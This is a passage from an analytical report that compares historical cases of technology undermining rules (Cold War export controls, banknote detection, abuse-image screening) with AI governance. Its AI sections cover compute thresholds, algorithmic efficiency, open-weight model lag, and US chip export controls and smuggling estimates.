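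| Who wanted the violation | Seller and buyer | Sender only | Both people sharing |
| Whose machine ran the technical control | The caller's own phone (Clipper) | The recipient's mail provider's | The listener's (copy protection), later YouTube's (Content ID) |
| Which intermediaries remained | Phone makers, carriers, cloud companies | Mail providers, banks, card networks | Streaming services, YouTube, internet providers |
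| What took over | Nothing complete, only narrower ways to get access | Filters and sender authentication | Licensed streaming and Content ID |
| How much violation was left | The government dropped most of the rule, and encryption became the default | Nearly half of all email sent, but very little of what people see | 29 percent of people surveyed in 2023 used unlicensed sources |

The table suggests four predictions about what happens when technology weakens a rule:

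1. Control over copies of information fails before control over scarce physical goods.
2. A technical control lasts when the owner of the machine wants it, and fails when the owner is its target.
3. Enforcement moves to the intermediaries that remain.
4. Norms hold among a few identifiable actors who deal with each other repeatedly.

These predictions come from failures, so they need testing on cases where control held or partly held. Three such cases are the Cold War embargo on computers, copiers that detect banknotes, and the screening of uploads for images of child sexual abuse. A 2013 agreement to control hacking software is a more recent failure.

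### Scarce goods and free copies

Each additional machine has to be smuggled, but a program only has to be smuggled once, because it can be copied a million times the same afternoon. Police can also seize the next shipment of machines, but they can't make people forget a published method.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found that information is much harder to govern than physical things. Governments try to keep nuclear designs secret, but they can't take back a leak, and a determined country can do the research itself. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore concentrated on uranium, plutonium, weapons tests and missiles.

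President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Scarce material can't be the whole explanation, because Vermeer also notes that dozens of countries could build or acquire the weapons, and most of them chose not to.

The longest test involving computers is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies started it in 1949 and used it for 45 years to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe a very leaky system. Soviet buyers got restricted computers by going through third countries and falsely declaring the final customer, and Western governments overlooked most of the evasions they found.

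In the best-known evasion, in the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools and their electronics without using a third country. Norway's trade ministry listed its part of the sale as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's listed the machines as older models that CoCom didn't restrict. According to Galeev and Sastry, the equipment made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect. The United States punished both suppliers.

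Galeev and Sastry still conclude that CoCom worked, though they also call its results mixed. It could work despite the smuggling partly because each stolen computer served only one customer. Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM machine. PGP users didn't have to compete this way, because one person's copy didn't leave fewer for others. Soviet engineers also copied Western designs, but they still needed factories that could make reliable chips in large numbers.

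It is hard to say how much CoCom contributed to the Soviet Union's lag in computing. Soviet ministries bid against one another and often sent several spy agencies after the same machine, so they wasted much of what they got. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that hardware almost entirely determined computing power at the time, which made restricting hardware sensible.

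Illegal drugs show why the prediction needs the word "scarce". They are physical goods that almost every government prohibits, yet Behsat Ekici reports in the journal *All Azimuth* that the number of users worldwide rose 37 percent between 1998 and 2013. The population rose about 20 percent over the same period, so the proportion of people using drugs rose by about 14 percent. Prohibition may have kept it from rising further, but it didn't suppress the trade. Farmers can grow cannabis or opium poppies in many countries, so police who close one source soon face another.

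### Nadelmann's conditions

In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann argues that commitment and money aren't enough to make a worldwide ban succeed, because success also depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. An activity is hard to suppress if it needs few resources and little skill, is easy to hide, is unlikely to be reported, and is in strong demand with no good substitute.

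Music sharing met all of these conditions until streaming provided a substitute. Building a nuclear weapon takes enormous resources and is hard to hide. Spam is cheap to send and its senders hide well, but recipients willingly report it, and mail providers use those reports to improve their filters. These conditions explain the drug trade better than a simple division between goods and information does.

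Moral agreement also affects whether a ban works. Nadelmann found that bans on piracy, slavery and drug trafficking developed in similar stages. Governments at first tolerated the activity or took part in it. Later it became disreputable, campaigners pressed for treaties, and most countries made it a crime. Only some bans reached a last stage in which the activity almost disappeared. Efforts to ban strong encryption never got far through these stages, since governments, banks and ordinary users all had good reasons to want it.

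### Hacking software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom ended in 1994, and a looser group called the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. In December 2013 the 41 members added "intrusion software" to the lists, meaning programs that secretly get around a device's defences to take data or control it. They were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

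The wording was unusual because software spreads so easily. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and command intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They left out the software itself, because controlling it would have made an exporter of anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone.

Security researchers objected strongly when the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015. To fix a flaw, a researcher often has to send a working demonstration of how to exploit it to a colleague or software company abroad, and the proposal could have required a licence for that. The department withdrew it, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. American rules did not take effect until 2022.

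The controls had some effect on companies that governments could find. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which then had to ask permission for each sale outside the European Union. But the trade as a whole kept growing, and Chatham House says brokers and resellers have reportedly helped it expand despite export controls and trade bans.

This only partly supports the prediction that control over information fails early. The export controls would have had trouble even if spyware had been hard to copy, because its customers are mostly governments, including some that license the exports. In Nadelmann's terms, the ban is stuck at an early stage, where governments still take part in the activity.

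### Banknotes and the owner's wishes

Spam filters work for the computer's owner and have lasted, unlike CD copy protection, which worked against the owner and failed. Banknote detection is harder to explain, because it has lasted for more than twenty years even though it runs on the copier of the person it is meant to stop.

Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles with fixed spacing. A colour copier with a detector checks the scanned image for this pattern and does not print if it finds it. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out the pattern in 2002, after a Xerox machine would not copy his banknotes.

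Central banks later developed a separate system for home computers. A group of 27 central banks and note printers ran the project, and several leading hardware and software companies adopted the system voluntarily, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). Adobe put it into its image editor, Photoshop. The trade magazine GCN (2004) reported that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise this.

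From the mid-1980s, Xerox and Canon also developed a code of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers put on every page. The dots identify the machine and the time of printing, so they can lead police to a counterfeiter, though they don't block the printing itself.

Counterfeiting has stayed rare. In the first half of 2004, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, authorities removed about 307,000 fake euro notes, at a time when there were about 9 billion real ones. That works out at

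2 × 307,000 ÷ 9 billion ≈ 68 fakes per million notes a year.

The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives 14 counterfeits per million for 2025, about a fifth as many. A committee of the US National Academies warned in 2007 that better printers and software would let casual counterfeiters work like professional graphic artists within five to ten years. If that happened, it didn't lead to a large rise in counterfeit euros.

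Nobody can say how much of this is due to detection in copiers and software. Central banks also redesigned their notes, and the Federal Reserve and Department of the Treasury's *Counterfeit Deterrence* credits design and policing for the low level of fake dollars. The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* describes fakes marked "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" that have none of the security features of a real note, and anyone who can pass one of these has little need for a perfect copy.

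Banknote detection probably lasts because most people who own a copier never want to copy money, so few of them mind it. Most people who bought CDs had some reason to copy them. Anyone who wants to avoid the detector can use a program without one, but this helps other people much less than a song with its copy protection removed does. A counterfeiter still needs convincing paper and a hologram for each note, and has to persuade somebody to accept it.

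The prediction therefore needs a correction. A technical control can survive on a machine owned by the person it restricts if few owners want to defeat it and one owner's success does little to help the others, but it is vulnerable if either condition fails.

### Child abuse images on servers and phones

Images of child sexual abuse are as easy to copy as songs, yet control over them has held in part, so ease of copying alone doesn't determine whether control fails. Control has held mainly because nearly every country prohibits the images and large companies don't want them on their servers.

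The usual tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. This produces a list of numbers that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. When a user uploads a photo, the company compares its numbers with those of known abuse images. American law does not generally require companies to search for these images, but they must report any they find.

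In August 2021 Apple proposed running a similar check on its customers' phones. The phone would have compared photos with a list of known images before uploading them to iCloud. Privacy advocates and many customers protested that a government could later force Apple to search for something else, such as political material. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in 2022.

This is close to a direct comparison, because the images and basic method were much the same and the main difference was whose machine did the checking. Companies have screened their own servers for more than fifteen years, but Apple never started checking its customers' phones, so nobody learned whether users could have defeated the check. Apple gave in to public opposition similar to the opposition Clipper had faced.

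Screening also has technical limits. It recognises only pictures that somebody has already found and added to the list, so new images get through. And it doesn't work on messages that the company can't read.

### Where enforcement moves

The prediction that enforcement moves to intermediaries could prove wrong, though it sounds almost obvious because authorities will pursue whoever they can reach. They could instead give up or pursue individuals. The record companies sued individuals for five years before they stopped.

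In most of the other cases enforcement depended on a few companies from the start. CoCom's members had no power over Soviet factories, so they regulated Western manufacturers. Central banks couldn't watch every printer, so they went to the companies that made the printers and the software. Later in 2004 the European Central Bank asked for an EU law requiring manufacturers and importers to include banknote detection, evidently because it didn't want to rely entirely on voluntary cooperation.

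Spyware is a clearer example of enforcement moving, because the export controls came first. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware had infected phones through WhatsApp's servers. In October 2025 an American judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, but NSO needed a way to reach its victims' phones, and WhatsApp, which owned one, could sue.

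An intermediary can help enforce a law only while it can see or block the activity. In December 2023 Meta began to turn on end-to-end encryption by default in Messenger, which left it unable to screen the pictures in encrypted conversations. The American centre that collects companies' reports of suspected child abuse material received about 36 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall occurred because companies had begun to bundle related reports, and the 2024 reports covered about 29 million incidents. Encryption probably accounts for some of the rest. The figures measure how much companies detected, so the amount of abuse may not have fallen.

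The intermediary also needs a reason to act, and *Cox v. Sony* took one away from American internet providers. So the prediction is fairly reliable about where authorities will turn, but much less so about whether that will work.

### Norms among scientists and governments

Genetic engineering is a good comparison because scientists tried twice to restrain their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered microbes could escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers asked everyone to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks. In 1975, about 140 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could continue under restrictions. Vermeer cites the biochemist Paul Berg's judgment that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause.

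The second attempt concerned heritable changes to human embryos. Scientists called for a pause in 2015, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

Vermeer attributes the difference partly to the number of people involved. The DNA researchers of the 1970s were a relatively small community with a narrow technical question about safety. By 2018 far more people and money were involved, and the disagreement was also about ethics. The first pause was probably also easier to obey because everyone expected it to be short. And researchers relied on the norm alone only briefly, because the US government soon turned the Asilomar recommendations into official guidelines.

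He Jiankui's case also shows that knowing about a violation isn't enough. Ellickson's ranchers knew whose cattle had strayed and had an agreed way to respond, but the scientists who knew of He's plans had no comparable way to stop him.

CoCom had only 17 members, who dealt with each other for decades, and it still had trouble with cheating. It wasn't based on a treaty, and the United States was the only member that controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. Members couldn't easily check one another's export licences, and their companies wanted to sell to a large market. A small group makes a norm possible, but its members also have to notice cheating and be willing to punish it, as Ostrom's groups did.

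The central banks had an easier task because they needed cooperation from a modest number of manufacturers, none of which made much money from counterfeiters. A norm may hold among competitors with no particular loyalty to one another when they give up almost nothing by obeying it.

### How far to trust the predictions

Encryption, spam and music are famous partly because enforcement failed, so they can't show how often technology defeats a law. Colour copiers might have made counterfeiting laws unenforceable too, but counterfeiting stayed rare, so there has been no great public argument about them. All four predictions are therefore conditional. They cover what is likely to fail first and what may replace it, not how likely a new technology is to make a particular rule unenforceable. Including cases where control held reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, because those cases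 weren't chosen at random either.

Three cases are also very few for a table with six features, so it is easy to find a pattern that fits. Nor are the cases independent, since all involved American law and the same fast-growing internet at about the same time. The prediction about machine owners is the least certain, and it has already been corrected to account for banknote detection. The claim about information and scarce goods is better supported, because it follows from the cost of making another copy and is consistent with the cases of nuclear weapons and CoCom. Vermeer is cautious about all such comparisons and quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half."

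A more serious problem is that the violations these controls failed to stop were tolerable. A spam message that gets past a filter wastes a few seconds, and a pirated song costs somebody a little money. Vermeer thinks the national security risks from the spread of encryption were probably smaller than the risks people fear from AI. A control that stops nearly all violations may not be good enough if a single one could kill thousands of people.

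Suppose that each of n attempts has the same small chance q of getting past a control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A control that stops 99.9 percent of attempts has a q of 0.001. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the control would have to stop 99.999 percent of attempts, or something else would have to cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10. The problem is harder in practice because real attackers learn from their failures.

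This limits each prediction in a different way. If the dangerous thing is information, one leak can be enough to cause harm, and slowing its spread only gives people time to prepare. Control over scarce goods copes better with leaks when the harm requires a large quantity. A few smuggled computers, for example, did not give the Soviet Union a modern computer industry. A filter can last for decades because everybody wants it, but still miss the one message that mattered. Pressure on intermediaries fails if an attacker needs only one uncooperative host. A norm that nearly every scientist obeyed did not prevent the birth of the first gene-edited babies, because that took only one laboratory.

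## How quickly AI capability spreads beyond compute rules

Anyone can copy a finished AI model as easily as a song, so much of AI policy concerns the computers needed to train one. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to focus on computing power. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, but keeping people away from data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Only a few firms can design the chips, make them, or build the machines that print their circuits.

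In these respects compute is more like uranium than software. Governments care about compute mainly because it roughly predicts what a model can do, but the amount needed for a given capability falls every year.

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold puts extra legal duties on the developer of any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. The standard estimate of that number is

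C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need at least 44 days. In practice it takes longer, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data.

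The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets the threshold or is expected to, according to *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (PPC Land). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, and that the Commission can designate other models itself. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for its transparency and incident-reporting rules at 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order used the same threshold for reports to the federal government from October 2023 until January 2025.

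A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as models below it get more capable and more models pass it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that regulators must either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it reduces their workload but exempts models at least as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind.

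### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Each year, chips provide about 1.37 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, according to figures in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* At that rate, the hardware cost of a fixed number of operations falls tenfold in about seven years. Cheaper chips let more organisations afford a large training run, but they don't bring a model under a threshold, since the number of operations stays the same. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

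Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer with C₂ operations can match a model that took C₁ after

t = ln(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ ln r years.

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the EU's is 10²⁵. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model at California's threshold with one at the EU's after about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3).

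The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the researcher's judgement. The post's forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20-fold. MIRI researchers have proposed an international ban on large training runs, and fast progress makes that look more urgent.

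Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. This includes the later stages of training, which earlier estimates did not fully capture. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives a much lower figure, 2.5-fold, by averaging four earlier estimates and giving half the weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it.

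| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁵ operations to match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI, December 2025, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, December 2025, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

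For training, Epoch AI's figure is probably the best to use, so one year is a better guess than two. But all of these estimates are uncertain, because companies often don't publish their training compute, benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) soon become too easy to be useful, and developers tune their models to do well on them. Epoch AI found that the error bars on published estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

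It also isn't clear that small developers benefit as much from better algorithms as large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older kind of network. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in a small experiment and 26 times less in one thirty times larger. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gave a saving of more than 20,000-fold. If this is right, better algorithms help a developer with a small budget much less than the yearly rates suggest, which would be good news for compute rules. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and a developer who can afford 10²⁵ has a large budget.

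*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that to keep a compute threshold effective for more than a few months, a government would probably have to restrict research on algorithms as well. That is much harder than counting chips. It might be possible for now, because fairly few people can advance the field, but it would become far harder if AI systems could do the research. They could improve algorithms using chips that are only running a model, so a limit on training would not stop them.

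If the best improvements to algorithms show up only at large scale, researchers need large clusters to find them, and controls on chips would slow algorithmic progress too. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems kept accelerating their own improvement with a fixed stock of chips in 49 percent of simulations. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be the main obstacle.

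### Gains that training compute misses

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can take far less compute than training the original. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Unless a rule adds the original model's compute to the distilled model's total, a developer can stay under a threshold by building on a model that exceeded it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

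Developers and users can also get better answers by letting a model work for longer, or by having it try a question many times and picking the best result. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's emerging rules all ignore compute used this way. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a method of combining repeated attempts that let a model with only 4 billion weights perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI model.

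Other gains come from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a debugger and a code browser, and it became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Outsiders have since built similar systems. Some organisations also have assets, such as classified data, that the model's developer lacked when testing it. Goemans and colleagues conclude that tests before release cannot reveal everything people will do with a model, so governments should also regulate the systems built on it, the companies that provide it and the cloud services that run it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might prefer rules that place some of the responsibility on others, but their examples support the conclusion.

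The compute needed to run a model still costs money. Barnett notes that if a dangerous capability requires a lot of it, only large data centres may be able to provide enough, and governments could already be monitoring those.

Many harmful uses, however, need little computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of RAND, analysed scores for more than 5,000 downloadable models and found that the size needed to score 35 percent on a set of benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then used real cases to estimate the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns. Ten older chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for any one of these campaigns. The estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are capable enough, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven.

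Lowering the thresholds to cover such models would do more harm than good, because a falling limit would block lawful work before it reached the harmful campaigns. Puri also measured the compute needed for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, and all of it needed more than the campaigns did.

Small models are still well behind the best ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

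### Training spread over many sites

Governments can enforce a threshold only if they can find large training runs. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is visible to satellites and on the power grid. But newer methods let groups of chips in different places train one model, exchanging data over ordinary internet connections. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, modelled whether a well-funded developer could use these methods to avoid detection under the strictest proposal so far, a draft treaty that would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

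In the model, a developer using only unregistered clusters could reach 10²⁵ operations with about $31 million of hardware and 10²⁶ with about $3.8 billion. Reaching 10²⁵ this way costs roughly three times as much as using one data centre. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model no better than an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer could secretly pass California's threshold but get a much weaker model than its operation count suggests. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

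File sharing went through a similar change when it moved from Napster's central index to users' own computers. Once the newer programs worked well, people lost little by switching. But an AI developer who spreads its chips across many locations pays more for a worse model, and would probably do so only to escape a very burdensome rule.

Rahman recommends several countermeasures but does not expect any to be enough alone. The most promising is a register of chips with checks on their location, because a scattered network needs more chips than a single data centre. Rewards for whistleblowers should also help, since many people would have to install and maintain the equipment. A registration rule that counted a cluster's memory as well as its speed would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half. Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, and financial investigators could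 look for unexplained hardware purchases. Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everybody, and against monitoring traffic, which would be easy to evade. The register and whistleblower rewards would work less well against a government than against a private developer.

### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

The largest developers may keep their lead even as costs fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets better results from the same budget,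 including the developers with the biggest budgets.

Suppose one developer can train a model with 10²⁶ operations and another with 10²⁵, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After 2.1 years, the smaller developer can match the larger one's original model. But by then 10²⁶ operations can do what 10²⁷ did at the start, so the larger developer is still ahead by a factor of ten. It may be much further ahead if it has been buying more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the larger developer would have the equivalent of nearly 3 × 10²⁸ operations at the start.

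The largest developers will therefore usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and governments will get the earliest warning by having those developers test their models and report what they find. Others will reach the same capability after what Heim and Pilz call a "critical period", even if the first developer never shares its model. Governments can use that time to prepare, perhaps with help from the leading developer's more advanced models.

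This argument has exceptions. Some specialised biology models could be dangerous without needing much compute, so a small laboratory might build one first. A more advanced model may not help defenders much where attacking is far easier than defending, which may be true of biological weapons. The simple version also assumes that every developer has the same algorithms. Others will take longer to catch up if the leaders keep their improvements secret, although the critical period ends immediately if a leader publishes its weights.

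### How far behind open-weight models are

Most people who want a capability will wait for an open-weight model that has it rather than train their own. How long open-weight models lag behind the leading models is therefore a more direct measure of how fast capability spreads.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model on a combined index of AI benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

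An average over several months depends less on the date of the latest release. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind on average since January, according to its own combined index. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking, one of the capabilities that worry governments most. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

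The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on questions like those in a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate. The 93-day figure could therefore be too low.

It is less clear whether open-weight models are catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the same benchmarks shouldn't be used for every period, because each is informative for only a few years. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly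 since October 2025. Both can be true, because the gap widens when a leading company discovers something new and narrows as others copy it.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Companies usually have a model for some time before they release it, and they never release some models, so open-weight models are further behind the best private models than these figures show. The longer gap could give governments more time to prepare, but only if the companies tell them what the private models can do.

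A developer with a tenth of the compute would probably need a year or more to train an equivalent model, which is longer than even a lag of eight to ten months. A threshold on training therefore does little to stop people who can download a model that someone else has trained. They still need chips to run it, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a server with several AI chips but not in that of an ordinary computer.

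## Chip export controls from 2022 to 2026: smuggling and location checks

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. The agency in charge is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which helped run the encryption controls under an older name. The government has tightened and loosened the rules several times:

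| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Began to require licences for advanced chips going to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and extended them to more chips |
| January 2025 | Issued the "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits (lifted in July) |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule |
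| January 2026 | Agreed to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| May 2026 | Issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and added licence requirements for five more countries |

Many of the limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

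990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled some model weights as well as chips. Each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported chips whose total processing performance (TPP) added up to at most 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates that to about 50,000 H100s. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before finding a replacement.

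The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes Nvidia's H200 but not its newer Blackwell chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) bars sales to China from delaying American orders or exceeding half the number sold in the United States. It also requires an American laboratory to test samples and the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

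Until November a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would need 19 months at full speed to train Meta's Llama 3.1, so the threshold covers anyone renting enough to train a leading model quickly. Data centres that already provide this much have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

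The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries.

### How chips reach China

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but other firms make them outside the United States. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity and that American police have trouble intervening in trade that happens overseas.

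A typical smuggling scheme starts with a shell company or distributor, in a country such as Malaysia, that can legally import the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the company relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. The buyer can also be a real business in an unlikely industry. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

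Inspections don't always help. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a 2024 investigation into smugglers who had already sent their servers to China when they heard that an inspector was coming. They copied the servers' serial numbers and attached the copies to other machines.

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers online in 2024. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to trace some of the chips to universities.

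### How many chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume in two ways. It first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and for cases that nobody discovered. Suppose that 150,000 chips in the known cases really reached China. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the total is

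150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000.

If only 10 percent of the smuggling was detected, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80 percent was detected, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible and bases its central guess partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who do their own smuggling. This gives a somewhat higher figure, but the inputs are also rough, since a dealer might sell anything from 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

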